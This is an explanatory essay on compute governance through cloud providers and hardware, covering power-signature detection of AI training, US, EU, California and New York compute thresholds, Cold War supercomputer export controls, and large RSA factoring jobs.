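Some researchers want governments to oversee AI development partly through the records customers leave with providers when they rent GPUs. How well that would work depends on how much an outsider can learn about a computation without reading the program.

### Why regulate chips?

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating AI through its hardware because chips are detectable, people can be denied access to them, their computing power can be measured, and a few companies dominate their supply chain. Rules for those companies therefore affect almost every buyer. Large-scale training is especially easy to detect because it often takes thousands of chips in one data centre, which draws a great deal of power. Because computing power is easy to measure, a government can set a numerical limit and check whether it is being followed.

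A government could use these properties to find out who is developing advanced AI, influence which systems get built and act against anyone who breaks the rules. The argument is strongest for the largest training runs. Eight GPUs in a university basement are hard to detect, and no one can tell from the number of chips what they are computing.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and others, 2024) extends the argument by proposing that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Providers would protect the models their customers store, keep records of large computations, verify customers' identities and the type of work they run, and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal concentrates on the most advanced AI and relies mainly on data that providers already have. A company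 that runs its own chips, as Google and Meta do, has no outside provider to monitor it, so a government would have to regulate it directly.

### What a provider knows about a job

Suppose a start-up rents 8,000 H100s for 60 days to train a language model. When it opens the account, the provider learns a name, an email address and a means of payment. At the October 2026 transaction price, the job costs about $32 million, so the provider will also want a signed contract and evidence that the customer can pay. For a job of a few hundred dollars, a working credit card may be enough.

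The provider can see from the order how many chips the customer wants, of what type, and how closely connected they must be. A customer who pays extra for 8,000 GPUs on one fast network probably has a tightly coupled job.

Once the machines start, the provider measures how long they run, because it bills by the hour. This is enough to calculate an upper limit on the computation:

*maximum operations = GPUs × seconds × peak operations per second*

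An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so 8,000 of them can do at most 4.1 × 10²⁵ in 60 days. With 8-bit numbers the limit doubles to 8.3 × 10²⁵. Training programs often reach about 40% of the 16-bit peak, which would make the actual total about 1.7 × 10²⁵. The provider can therefore be sure that this job stayed below the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations and can guess that it passed the one at 10²⁵.

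The provider can see from its network equipment how much data moves and where it goes. During training, the servers exchange huge amounts of data with each other and send little to the outside world, while a chatbot service has many short exchanges with users on the internet. The provider can also measure the power draw, which for 8,000 H100s would be about 10 megawatts.

The provider normally doesn't know what code the customer runs, what data the program reads or what results it produces. On an ordinary rented machine it could often find out, because it controls the hardware and the software that the customer's own software runs on. But contracts and privacy law usually forbid it to look, and customers would leave if it did. Some newer chips can keep a customer's data encrypted in memory, so that even the provider can't read it. A provider knows less when it rents out a whole server, because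 the customer then controls the software that reports how busy the GPUs are. It knows more when it sells a managed training service, because it runs the program itself.

A single account may also show only part of a computation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart point out that one organisation could use several accounts that appear to belong to unrelated customers. It could split a computation among them at the same time, or start it in one account and continue it in another.

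### Telling training from other work

AI programs use low-precision numbers more often than other programs do, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that precision can separate training from inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer questions. Low precision does not rule out training, since developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers. Monitoring the GPU's memory might distinguish the two, because training repeatedly changes the numbers that make up a model and inference does not change them. Scher and Thiergart thought such monitoring might take up to three years to develop.

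Power use is a more promising signal. In most large training runs, all the GPUs calculate at the same time, exchange their results, wait for the slowest and start again, about once a second. Their power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier research in which training servers peaked together so consistently that a data centre could safely add only about 3% more of them to the same power supply, compared with 21% for inference servers. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), power use during inference also varies a lot, but randomly, because it follows users' demand.

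In 2026, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tried to detect AI training from readings that the GPU itself reports once a second, including power and memory use. They tested their detector on 20 ways of disguising training, each time leaving the one being tested out of the detector's own training data. Its average accuracy was 98.2%, but in the hardest case it caught only 42.6% of the training, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Because the operator's own software passes on these readings, a dishonest operator could replace them with readings recorded during an innocent job.

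Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. The probe took ten million readings a second, for five seconds at a time. They ran 17 open language models, ten times each in inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. They also ran 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle GPU, for a total of 930 recordings. A classifier first separated AI from non-AI recordings, then sorted the AI recordings into training and inference. It was right 97% of the time on language models it hadn't been trained on. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

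The clearest sign of training was the brief step in which the GPU updates the model. The GPU draws less power during this step because it spends most of it waiting for data from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings in which they tried to hide this step. The table gives the probable range for the detection rate of disguised training.

| Disguise | Classifier trained on normal work only | Classifier also trained on the other three disguises |
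|---|---|---|
| Splitting the update into small pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling the work | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing in decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Updating only a few added parameters, between long stretches of inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

An extra rule that looks for the dip in power raised the lowest figure in the last column from 48% to 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. These are good results for a five-second recording, but they come from one GPU and fairly small models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Every training recording also contained at least one complete update, while an inspector's five-second sample might not.

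### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every GPU would be impractical in a data centre with 100,000 of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether a single meter on the building's power supply could detect training instead. Such a meter might take only ten readings a second, and it measures the combined draw of everything in the building.

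The training cycle produces a repeating pattern in the meter's readings, but its frequency drifts as chips warm up and network links become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency misses it. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that divides the recording into short pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and finds the strongest signal whose frequency changes only slowly from piece to piece. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of the training runs whose operators weren't trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a large training run. The method needed only two meter readings a second.

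They also tested eight ways of hiding the beat. The only one that worked well was to vary greatly how much data the GPUs process before each update. The most effective version hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method still detected 87% of the runs disguised this way. The disguise didn't slow the GPUs, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation and needed 93% more to reach the same quality. If a very large run also needed 93% more, a $243 million computation would cost $469 million. Kimpson and colleagues measured this increase on a model with only 30 million parameters, so it could be quite different for a large one.

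All the power readings in this study came from a simulation. The training part follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against a real data centre. An operator could also install batteries that charge and discharge with each cycle, which some data centres may want anyway to protect the grid. The inspector would then need a meter between the batteries and the GPUs.

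False alarms matter as much as missed training runs. Checking a data centre every five minutes means 288 checks a day, so a 1% error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest one. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by combining the evidence over time, with a target of one false accusation for every 1,000 honest data centres, however long the monitoring lasts. The problem is harder for a provider with many small customers. If 10 out of 1,000 customers are secretly training models, a classifier that correctly identifies 97% of each group would flag about 40 customers, of whom about 30 would be innocent.

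### US rules on remote access

No law in force in December 2026 requires providers to routinely report to a government what all their customers compute. The United States regulates who may rent large numbers of advanced chips, while the EU and two American states regulate the developers of very large AI models.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, had decided in 2009 that selling computing power through the cloud wasn't an export. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 greatly narrows this exemption. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third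 countries to get around existing restrictions.

Anyone who exports or transfers the chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

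Renting 750 H100s costs about $2,100 an hour at the October transaction price. These GPUs would complete 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year of training at 40% of their peak speed, just under the EU's threshold for a single model.

The limit applies to each data centre, or to several together if their operators have linked them to share work. A company could therefore stay below it by renting 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, though training one large model across them would be slow. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also applies when someone puts chips to a new use years after the original sale.

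Data centres and chip exporters must check who owns or controls their customers. According to a passage Johnson (2026) quotes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule is meant to hinder the training of advanced AI models. But the threshold is based on the computing power provided, so a Chinese company's weather simulation generally counts as much as its AI training. The rule exempts some commercial recommender systems and doesn't affect an American company that uses its own GPUs for its own work.

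BIS had already made customer checks part of its policy for direct sales. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, a licence to sell certain chips to China depends partly on checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### The know-your-customer proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department, which includes BIS, proposed much wider duties for American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. As the law firm DWT (2024) explains, these companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report transactions that could allow a foreign customer to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would have applied to all foreign customers, regardless of their size or what they computed. A company using its own machines would have had nothing to report, because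 it has no customer.

The proposal hasn't become law, as far as public records show. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The official text, which Justia (2024) reproduces, relies on two presidential orders. Trump issued the first, on identity checks, in January 2021. Biden issued the second, on AI, in 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation removed the main legal basis for the proposed reports on AI training, but not the basis for the identity checks.

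The revoked order also required companies to report any very large computing cluster they acquired, including its location and total computing power. These reports would have given the government information about AI companies' own hardware, which the identity checks wouldn't have provided.

### Thresholds for AI developers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong for that model. The Act mainly covers models that developers release or use to serve customers, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for research or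 internal work.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

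New York's RAISE Act also has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Whether a company counts as a developer depends on what it has trained, so keeping a model private doesn't exempt the company.

On H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 6.9 million GPU-hours, which would cost $24 million at $3.50 per GPU-hour. The higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, takes 69 million GPU-hours and would cost $243 million. A company with 100,000 H100s could reach that threshold in 29 days.

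| Rule | Who has to act | Trigger | Non-AI work | A company's internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, in force | chip exporters and data centres | over 12 million TPP for companies based in Macau or an embargoed country | generally counts | US companies' own use is exempt |
| US know-your-customer proposal, not enacted | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | a foreign customer, or foreign training of certain large models | identity checks only | exempt |
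| EU AI Act, in force | the model's developer | over 10²⁵ FLOP of training | exempt | mostly exempt if it stays purely internal |
| California SB 53, in force | the model's developer | over 10²⁶ operations of training, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | exempt | included |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | the model's developer | over 10²⁶ operations of training and $500 million in revenue | exempt | included |

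The EU and the two states rely on developers to count their own operations. A provider's bills would be a useful check on these counts because they give an upper limit on any computation in its data centres, but none of the three laws requires the provider to submit them. The thresholds also do not cover other large computations, such as breaking an encryption key.

### Would monitoring expose customers' secrets?

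Cloud customers have good reason to keep their work private. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out GPUs and also develop AI models, so a start-up may not want its provider to know when it trains a new model or how large that model is. Detailed measurements can reveal even more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from physical signals, the same kind of evidence an inspector would collect.

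*Governing Through the Cloud* addresses this concern by relying mostly on information that providers already hold, such as the number of chips and how long they ran. An inspector can also choose coarser measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings. A meter for a whole building reveals less about any one customer because it measures thousands of GPUs together and takes only a few readings a second.

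Coarse measurements protect customers' secrets better but leave more doubt about what customers are doing. If an inspector may read a customer's code after an alarm, the customer's privacy depends on how often false alarms occur. A provider could also report only the totals for jobs above a threshold, so officials would learn nothing about smaller jobs.

### The burden on researchers and small providers

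Identity checks cost money, and their fixed costs would weigh most on small and medium-sized providers. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the 2024 proposal would have required audits and government approval of each provider's identity checks, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the response from the industry group i2Coalition, notes that most of the group's members are small or medium-sized businesses. A compliance officer who costs $150,000 a year takes 3% of the revenue of a provider with $5 million in sales, and a negligible share of Amazon's.

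The identity checks would also have affected many people who pose no risk, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. A foreign graduate student who wanted one GPU for an afternoon might have had to prove their identity and wait for approval, which would have removed much of the benefit of renting by the hour.

A size threshold largely solves this problem. An academic with eight H100s would need about a century to reach 10²⁵ operations. Checks that began at a few hundred GPUs would not affect most researchers, and customers of that size already negotiate contracts. But someone can split a large job into small ones across accounts, so the provider still needs some way to recognise accounts that belong together.

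If governments adopted power monitoring, some large scientific simulations could be flagged. Kimpson and colleagues warn that their method detects a regular cycle in power use, whatever program produces it. A fluid simulation that alternates between calculation and communication could be flagged if each step takes about a second. Scientists could avoid most of the trouble by declaring the job in advance and letting an inspector run a short sample of it, but they would then have to show someone the code.

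## Would monitoring compute catch computations like these?

Factoring RSA-896, a single problem in number theory, occupied more than a thousand GPUs for ten days. That is small compared with the AI training runs lawmakers had in mind when they set their thresholds.

### Factoring on the scale used for AI training

One way to compare the two is to work out how many training operations the same chips could have done in the same time:

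*equivalent operations = GPU-years × 31.5 million seconds × peak operations per second*

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so the 30 GPU-years for RSA-896 are equivalent to about 10²⁴ operations. This is a tenth of the EU's threshold (10²⁵) and a hundredth of California's and New York's (10²⁶). The table treats all the GPUs as H100s.

| Computation | GPU time | Equivalent operations | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
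|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 | 701 GPU-hours | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| Search for the HAWK attack | at most 3.3 GPU-years | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1% | 0.1% |
| RSA-260 | 13.5 GPU-years | 4.3 × 10²³ | 4% | 0.4% |
| RSA-896 | 30 GPU-years | 9.5 × 10²³ | 9% | 0.9% |
| RSA-280 (estimate) | 72 GPU-years | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 23% | 2.3% |
| A 1,024-bit key (estimate) | 900 GPU-years | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 280% | 28% |

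Only the computation for the 1,024-bit key exceeds either threshold. At 40% of peak speed, which is typical in training, it would be equivalent to 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU's threshold.

The factoring programs did far fewer operations than these figures, which are the most the chips could have done. An H100 reaches 10¹⁵ operations per second only when it multiplies matrices of low-precision numbers. Sieving uses whole-number arithmetic, which an H100 does at about 30 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The true count for RSA-896 would therefore probably be below 3 × 10²², and very few of those would be floating-point operations.

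Since the thresholds apply only to AI training, a company could factor a hundred 1,024-bit keys without having to notify anyone under these laws.

The US rule on remote access can cover code-breaking, but only above its limit of about 750 H100s. The RSA-896 job averaged about 1,100 GPUs, so a data centre would have needed a licence to provide that many H100s to a Chinese company. The RSA-260 job averaged about 350 and would have stayed below the limit. Neither job fell under the rule, because Lu and Weis both used their American employers' machines.

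Code-breaking doesn't always need GPUs. DeepMind's repeat of the RSA forgery used only 16, so a monitoring system that counted GPUs would have missed almost all of the computation.

### Who would notice?

A cloud provider would certainly notice an order for enough compute to factor RSA-896. It might also ask what the machines were for, and the customer could truthfully answer "research in number theory". Factoring a published challenge number is legal, but the same program can attack a stranger's key if the user gives it a different number. Even a provider that read the program would still have to find out whose number the customer was factoring.

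The power monitors researchers have built to detect AI training wouldn't help much. GPUs work independently during sieving, so there is no reason for their power use to rise and fall together. A good detector would correctly classify the job as something other than training, and the inspector would not investigate further. The matrix step might cause a false alarm because it runs in regular rounds, as training does. Customers can also split up the work or misdescribe it.

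The smaller attacks would attract no attention. In 2015, $75 of cloud computing was enough to break a 512-bit key, and a provider has no reason to question a bill that small.

If an organisation owns its machines, only its own staff can see the work done on them. When Heinrichs and Januszewski factored RSA-155, the university computing centre's administrators could see who was using its GPUs, but would have had no reason to object to ordinary academic research. An intelligence agency's administrators would know they were helping to break a key, because that would be their job. Another government could at best estimate how many chips the agency had bought.

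Managers at an AI company could find out the most, because they have the cluster's logs and can read the source code. An employee's instructions to an AI agent may also leave a written account of the work. These records help only if someone checks them, and a run like RSA-896 might not prompt a check. It drew about one megawatt of extra power, less than 0.1% of the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic's fleet, and a low-priority job in the gaps between others is not unusual. Weis gives the date and the factors in his announcement but doesn't mention who approved the run, so the public can't tell whether Anthropic's managers knew about it in advance.

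### The supercomputer controls

Governments have tried to limit large computations through hardware before. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, an American company needed government approval to export almost any computer to a communist country. The aim was to slow nuclear weapons design, code-breaking and other military work.

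Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) give the main history of these controls in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the US government. They judge that the policy worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected, with few known cases of hostile countries secretly obtaining powerful Western computers.

Personal computers made the old policy impossible to enforce because factories in many countries produced millions of them and dealers sold them everywhere. In January 1985 the US government stopped controlling the first models, including the IBM PC-XT, and concentrated on more powerful machines. It then had to define a supercomputer and keep changing the definition.

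| Date | What counted as a supercomputer |
|---|---|
| 1984 | about ten named machines, under an agreement with Japan |
| December 1988 | over 160 million FLOP per second (proposed) |
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops or more |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops or more |

The figure proposed in 1988 was the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer. Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second, are roughly equivalent to millions of FLOP per second, but they also count whole-number arithmetic, so this measure suited code-breaking better than a strict count of FLOP. In 64-bit arithmetic, a single H100 is about 170,000 times as fast as the 1991 limit.

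The controls also included monitoring. Depending on the country, a foreign buyer of a supercomputer might have to accept 24-hour surveillance of the machine, software that recorded what it was doing, and restrictions on who could use it. These conditions were practical because there were few supercomputers, each cost tens of millions of dollars, and there were few enough manufacturers for officials to deal with them directly.

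Every change to the limit took long negotiations between the government, the industry and Japan, while computers kept getting faster. By 1993 the law classed companies that made desktop workstations as supercomputer manufacturers. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics that year, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations exceeded it.

### When can a government enforce a limit?

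According to Goodman and colleagues, controls on computers make sense only if important military problems require a powerful computer, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and some feature of the machines makes control possible. If either of the first two conditions is missing, there is no reason to have controls, and if the third is missing, the controls won't work.

They turned these conditions into a test that gives a range for the limit:

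*fastest machine that nobody can control < limit ≤ slowest machine that can do the dangerous work*

The lower end depended on what hostile countries could build for themselves and which Western machines were too widespread to control. A computer was harder to control if it was small, if manufacturers sold many of them through many dealers, or if the buyer could easily add processors later. In mid-1995 the lower end was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, already about three times the legal limit.

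For the upper end, they reviewed about 700 US military applications and asked some of the engineers what the least powerful computer was that would have been good enough. Most applications needed less than the uncontrollable level. Among those that needed more, one group began at about 7,000 Mtops and another at about 10,000.

There was therefore still room for a limit in 1995, but they expected the uncontrollable level to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. That would take it past the start of the first group within about two years and past the start of the other by the end of the decade. They recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year.

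Their interviews also undermined some of the traditional reasons for the controls. The designers of the first nuclear weapons had used mechanical calculators, and by 1995 a personal computer was more than enough for a basic design. More advanced designs depended as much on data from nuclear tests as on fast computers. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a mainframe of 189 Mtops, but its senior computing staff estimated that 0.8 Mtops would have been just enough.

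Other work did need a supercomputer. One set of submarine simulations took 10 to 20 hours per run on a Cray of more than 21,000 Mtops, and engineers had to repeat the run at least 2,000 times, for a total of between two and five years of machine time. The program couldn't easily be split across many processors, so a country without such a machine had little chance of doing the same work.

### What clusters did to the controls

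Code-breaking had been one of the main reasons for the controls, but Goodman and colleagues concluded that it could no longer justify a limit. A brute-force search is easy to divide among ordinary workstations, so a country with modest resources could succeed against a narrow target, such as one cipher used by one foreign government.

Clusters of workstations were much worse than integrated supercomputers at tightly coupled work. They did well at some simulations of molecules but couldn't compete at weather prediction. In most of the cases Goodman and colleagues cite, adding machines beyond the first 8 to 12 brought little gain. Officials had no approved way to calculate a cluster's rating in Mtops. The limit applied to individual computers, so a buyer could assemble a cluster from computers that were all below it.

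When RSA-155 was factored in 1999, the sieving ran on workstations and PCs, and the matrix step ran on a Cray. Export controls on supercomputers could have obstructed the matrix step but not the sieving. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for members of Congress, eventually defined high-performance computers to include clusters of easily available PCs.

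By 1998 the limit for civilian buyers in countries of moderate concern was 7,000 Mtops, 36 times the 1991 limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that, except for nuclear weapons, the government hadn't worked out how particular countries might use such computers or how much performance they would need.

Goodman and Wolcott repeated their study that year with Patrick Homer. CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* concluded that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". The government announced the study in a press release headlined *Advances in Computer Technology Make Export Controls More Difficult*, and in 1999 it made further major changes to the controls, based largely on the study.

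Data-centre GPUs would do better on the 1995 test than workstations did, because few companies make them and few buy them in bulk. A limit on training the largest AI models is probably enforceable. Sieving is harder to control because gaming cards are fairly good at it, and no government could realistically track everyone who buys them. The RTX 5070 Ti took 1.7 times as long as the H100 to factor RSA-100. At the same ratio, factoring RSA-896 on gaming cards would take about 50 card-years, or a month on 600 cards, though the larger sieve might not fit in their memory.

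### Criticism of AI thresholds

Critics see problems in today's AI thresholds that resemble those of the 1990s. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She therefore considered fixed thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The computation needed for code-breaking can fall even faster. A limit of 1,000 core-years would have covered the RSA forgery of September 2026 but not DeepMind's repeat of it less than two months later.

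Pilz, Heim and Brown pointed out in 2023 that greater efficiency lets more people afford a given capability, but the organisations with the most computing power can also use the better methods, and they usually reach new capabilities first. A government that watches the largest developers may therefore get early warning of a dangerous capability, but it can't expect to confine that capability to those developers for long.

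Developers can also build on existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets similar abilities with much less computation. Either job may look too small to attract attention.

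A training threshold also doesn't count inference, even though a model often gives better answers when it can reason for longer or make many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold might become as powerful as models above it in this way, although a model as weak as GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times as much inference. Including inference in the threshold would be awkward, because the same model could be above or below it depending on how a customer used it. The search for the HAWK attack used $100,000 worth of inference, none of which counted towards the model's training total.

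Developers have also learned to train models across several data centres that exchange data less often. This weakens one of the best arguments for monitoring hardware, which is that a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place.

Thresholds can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, including 81 that will have passed 10²⁶. Regulators would then have to oversee many models no longer near the frontier, much as export officials in the early 1990s had to process licences for workstations.

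### A filter for the largest projects

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as one tool among many. A regulator can't test every AI model in detail, so it needs an easy way to decide which ones to examine. Training compute suits this purpose because it correlates with capability and is easier to measure than most other inputs. The regulator can then test the selected models for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler think the debate over whether to use compute or capability thresholds is misguided, because a regulator can use both.

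For AI training, this answers much of the criticism. A filter can be useful even if it includes some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, as long as the regulator updates it and doesn't assume that every model below its threshold is safe. The supercomputer controls were harder to make work, because they failed if a country obtained an uncontrolled machine that was powerful enough.

The defence doesn't apply to code-breaking. Looking at the largest AI models first makes sense because larger models are generally more capable, but the harm from breaking a key depends on what the key protects. A 512-bit key that protects a company's email may matter far more to an attacker than RSA-896, which protects nothing, although factoring RSA-896 takes hundreds of thousands of times as much work.

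### Replacing the keys

The owner of a weak key can replace it with a 2,048-bit key without knowing who the attackers are or what machines they have. Idle GPUs, a cheap cloud provider or a fleet hidden from every government would not help an attacker break the new key.

1,024-bit RSA keys are already too weak for US government systems. Encryption Consulting (2026) reports that NIST requires a security strength of at least 112 bits and has proposed raising this to 128. A 1,024-bit key provides only about 80 bits, according to *Is RSA broken?*, and a 2,048-bit key about 112. Reaching 128 requires a 3,072-bit key, as Regenscheid (2026) shows in a presentation for NIST.

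NIST now plans to retire RSA altogether, mainly because a large quantum computer could factor even long keys. It published the final plan in October 2026 as *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The dates below come from EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

| Deadline | What changes |
|---|---|
| end of 2030 | the most sensitive federal systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys |
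| after 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and similar methods |
| end of 2031 | the most sensitive federal systems must use post-quantum signatures |
| after 2035 | NIST disallows RSA and similar methods |

Organisations may still use a deprecated method at their own risk, but once NIST disallows it, they can no longer use it under NIST's standards. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the deprecation covers every approved RSA key size. A longer RSA key is therefore only a temporary solution. NIST's dates don't generally bind private companies, whose deadlines depend on their own regulators and suppliers.

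Replacing cryptography is slow. According to EconoTimes, NIST estimates that the new methods could take 10 to 20 years to spread through existing technology. In October 2026 Congress's auditors found that none of the 24 federal agencies they examined had fully carried out the three preparations they checked. Many agencies lacked experts, a list of the systems they needed to change, or a way to pay for the work. Some old devices can't accept longer keys, so their owners have to replace the hardware.

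New keys also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. If a company encrypted its traffic with a 1,024-bit RSA key in 2010, an eavesdropper who kept a copy can wait until factoring the key is cheap enough. Monitoring might expose such an attack if the eavesdropper had to rent many GPUs from a provider that knew what to look for. It would do little against a state with its own data centre, which is the attacker most likely to have stored the traffic for that long.

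A longer encryption key makes code-breaking take more computation, but weapons design and AI training have no equivalent defense. A government can't increase the computation another country needs to simulate submarines, and a developer's training run doesn't depend on any setting that a potential victim controls. Restricting or monitoring hardware may therefore still be worthwhile for these computations, even if it works only against the largest projects.
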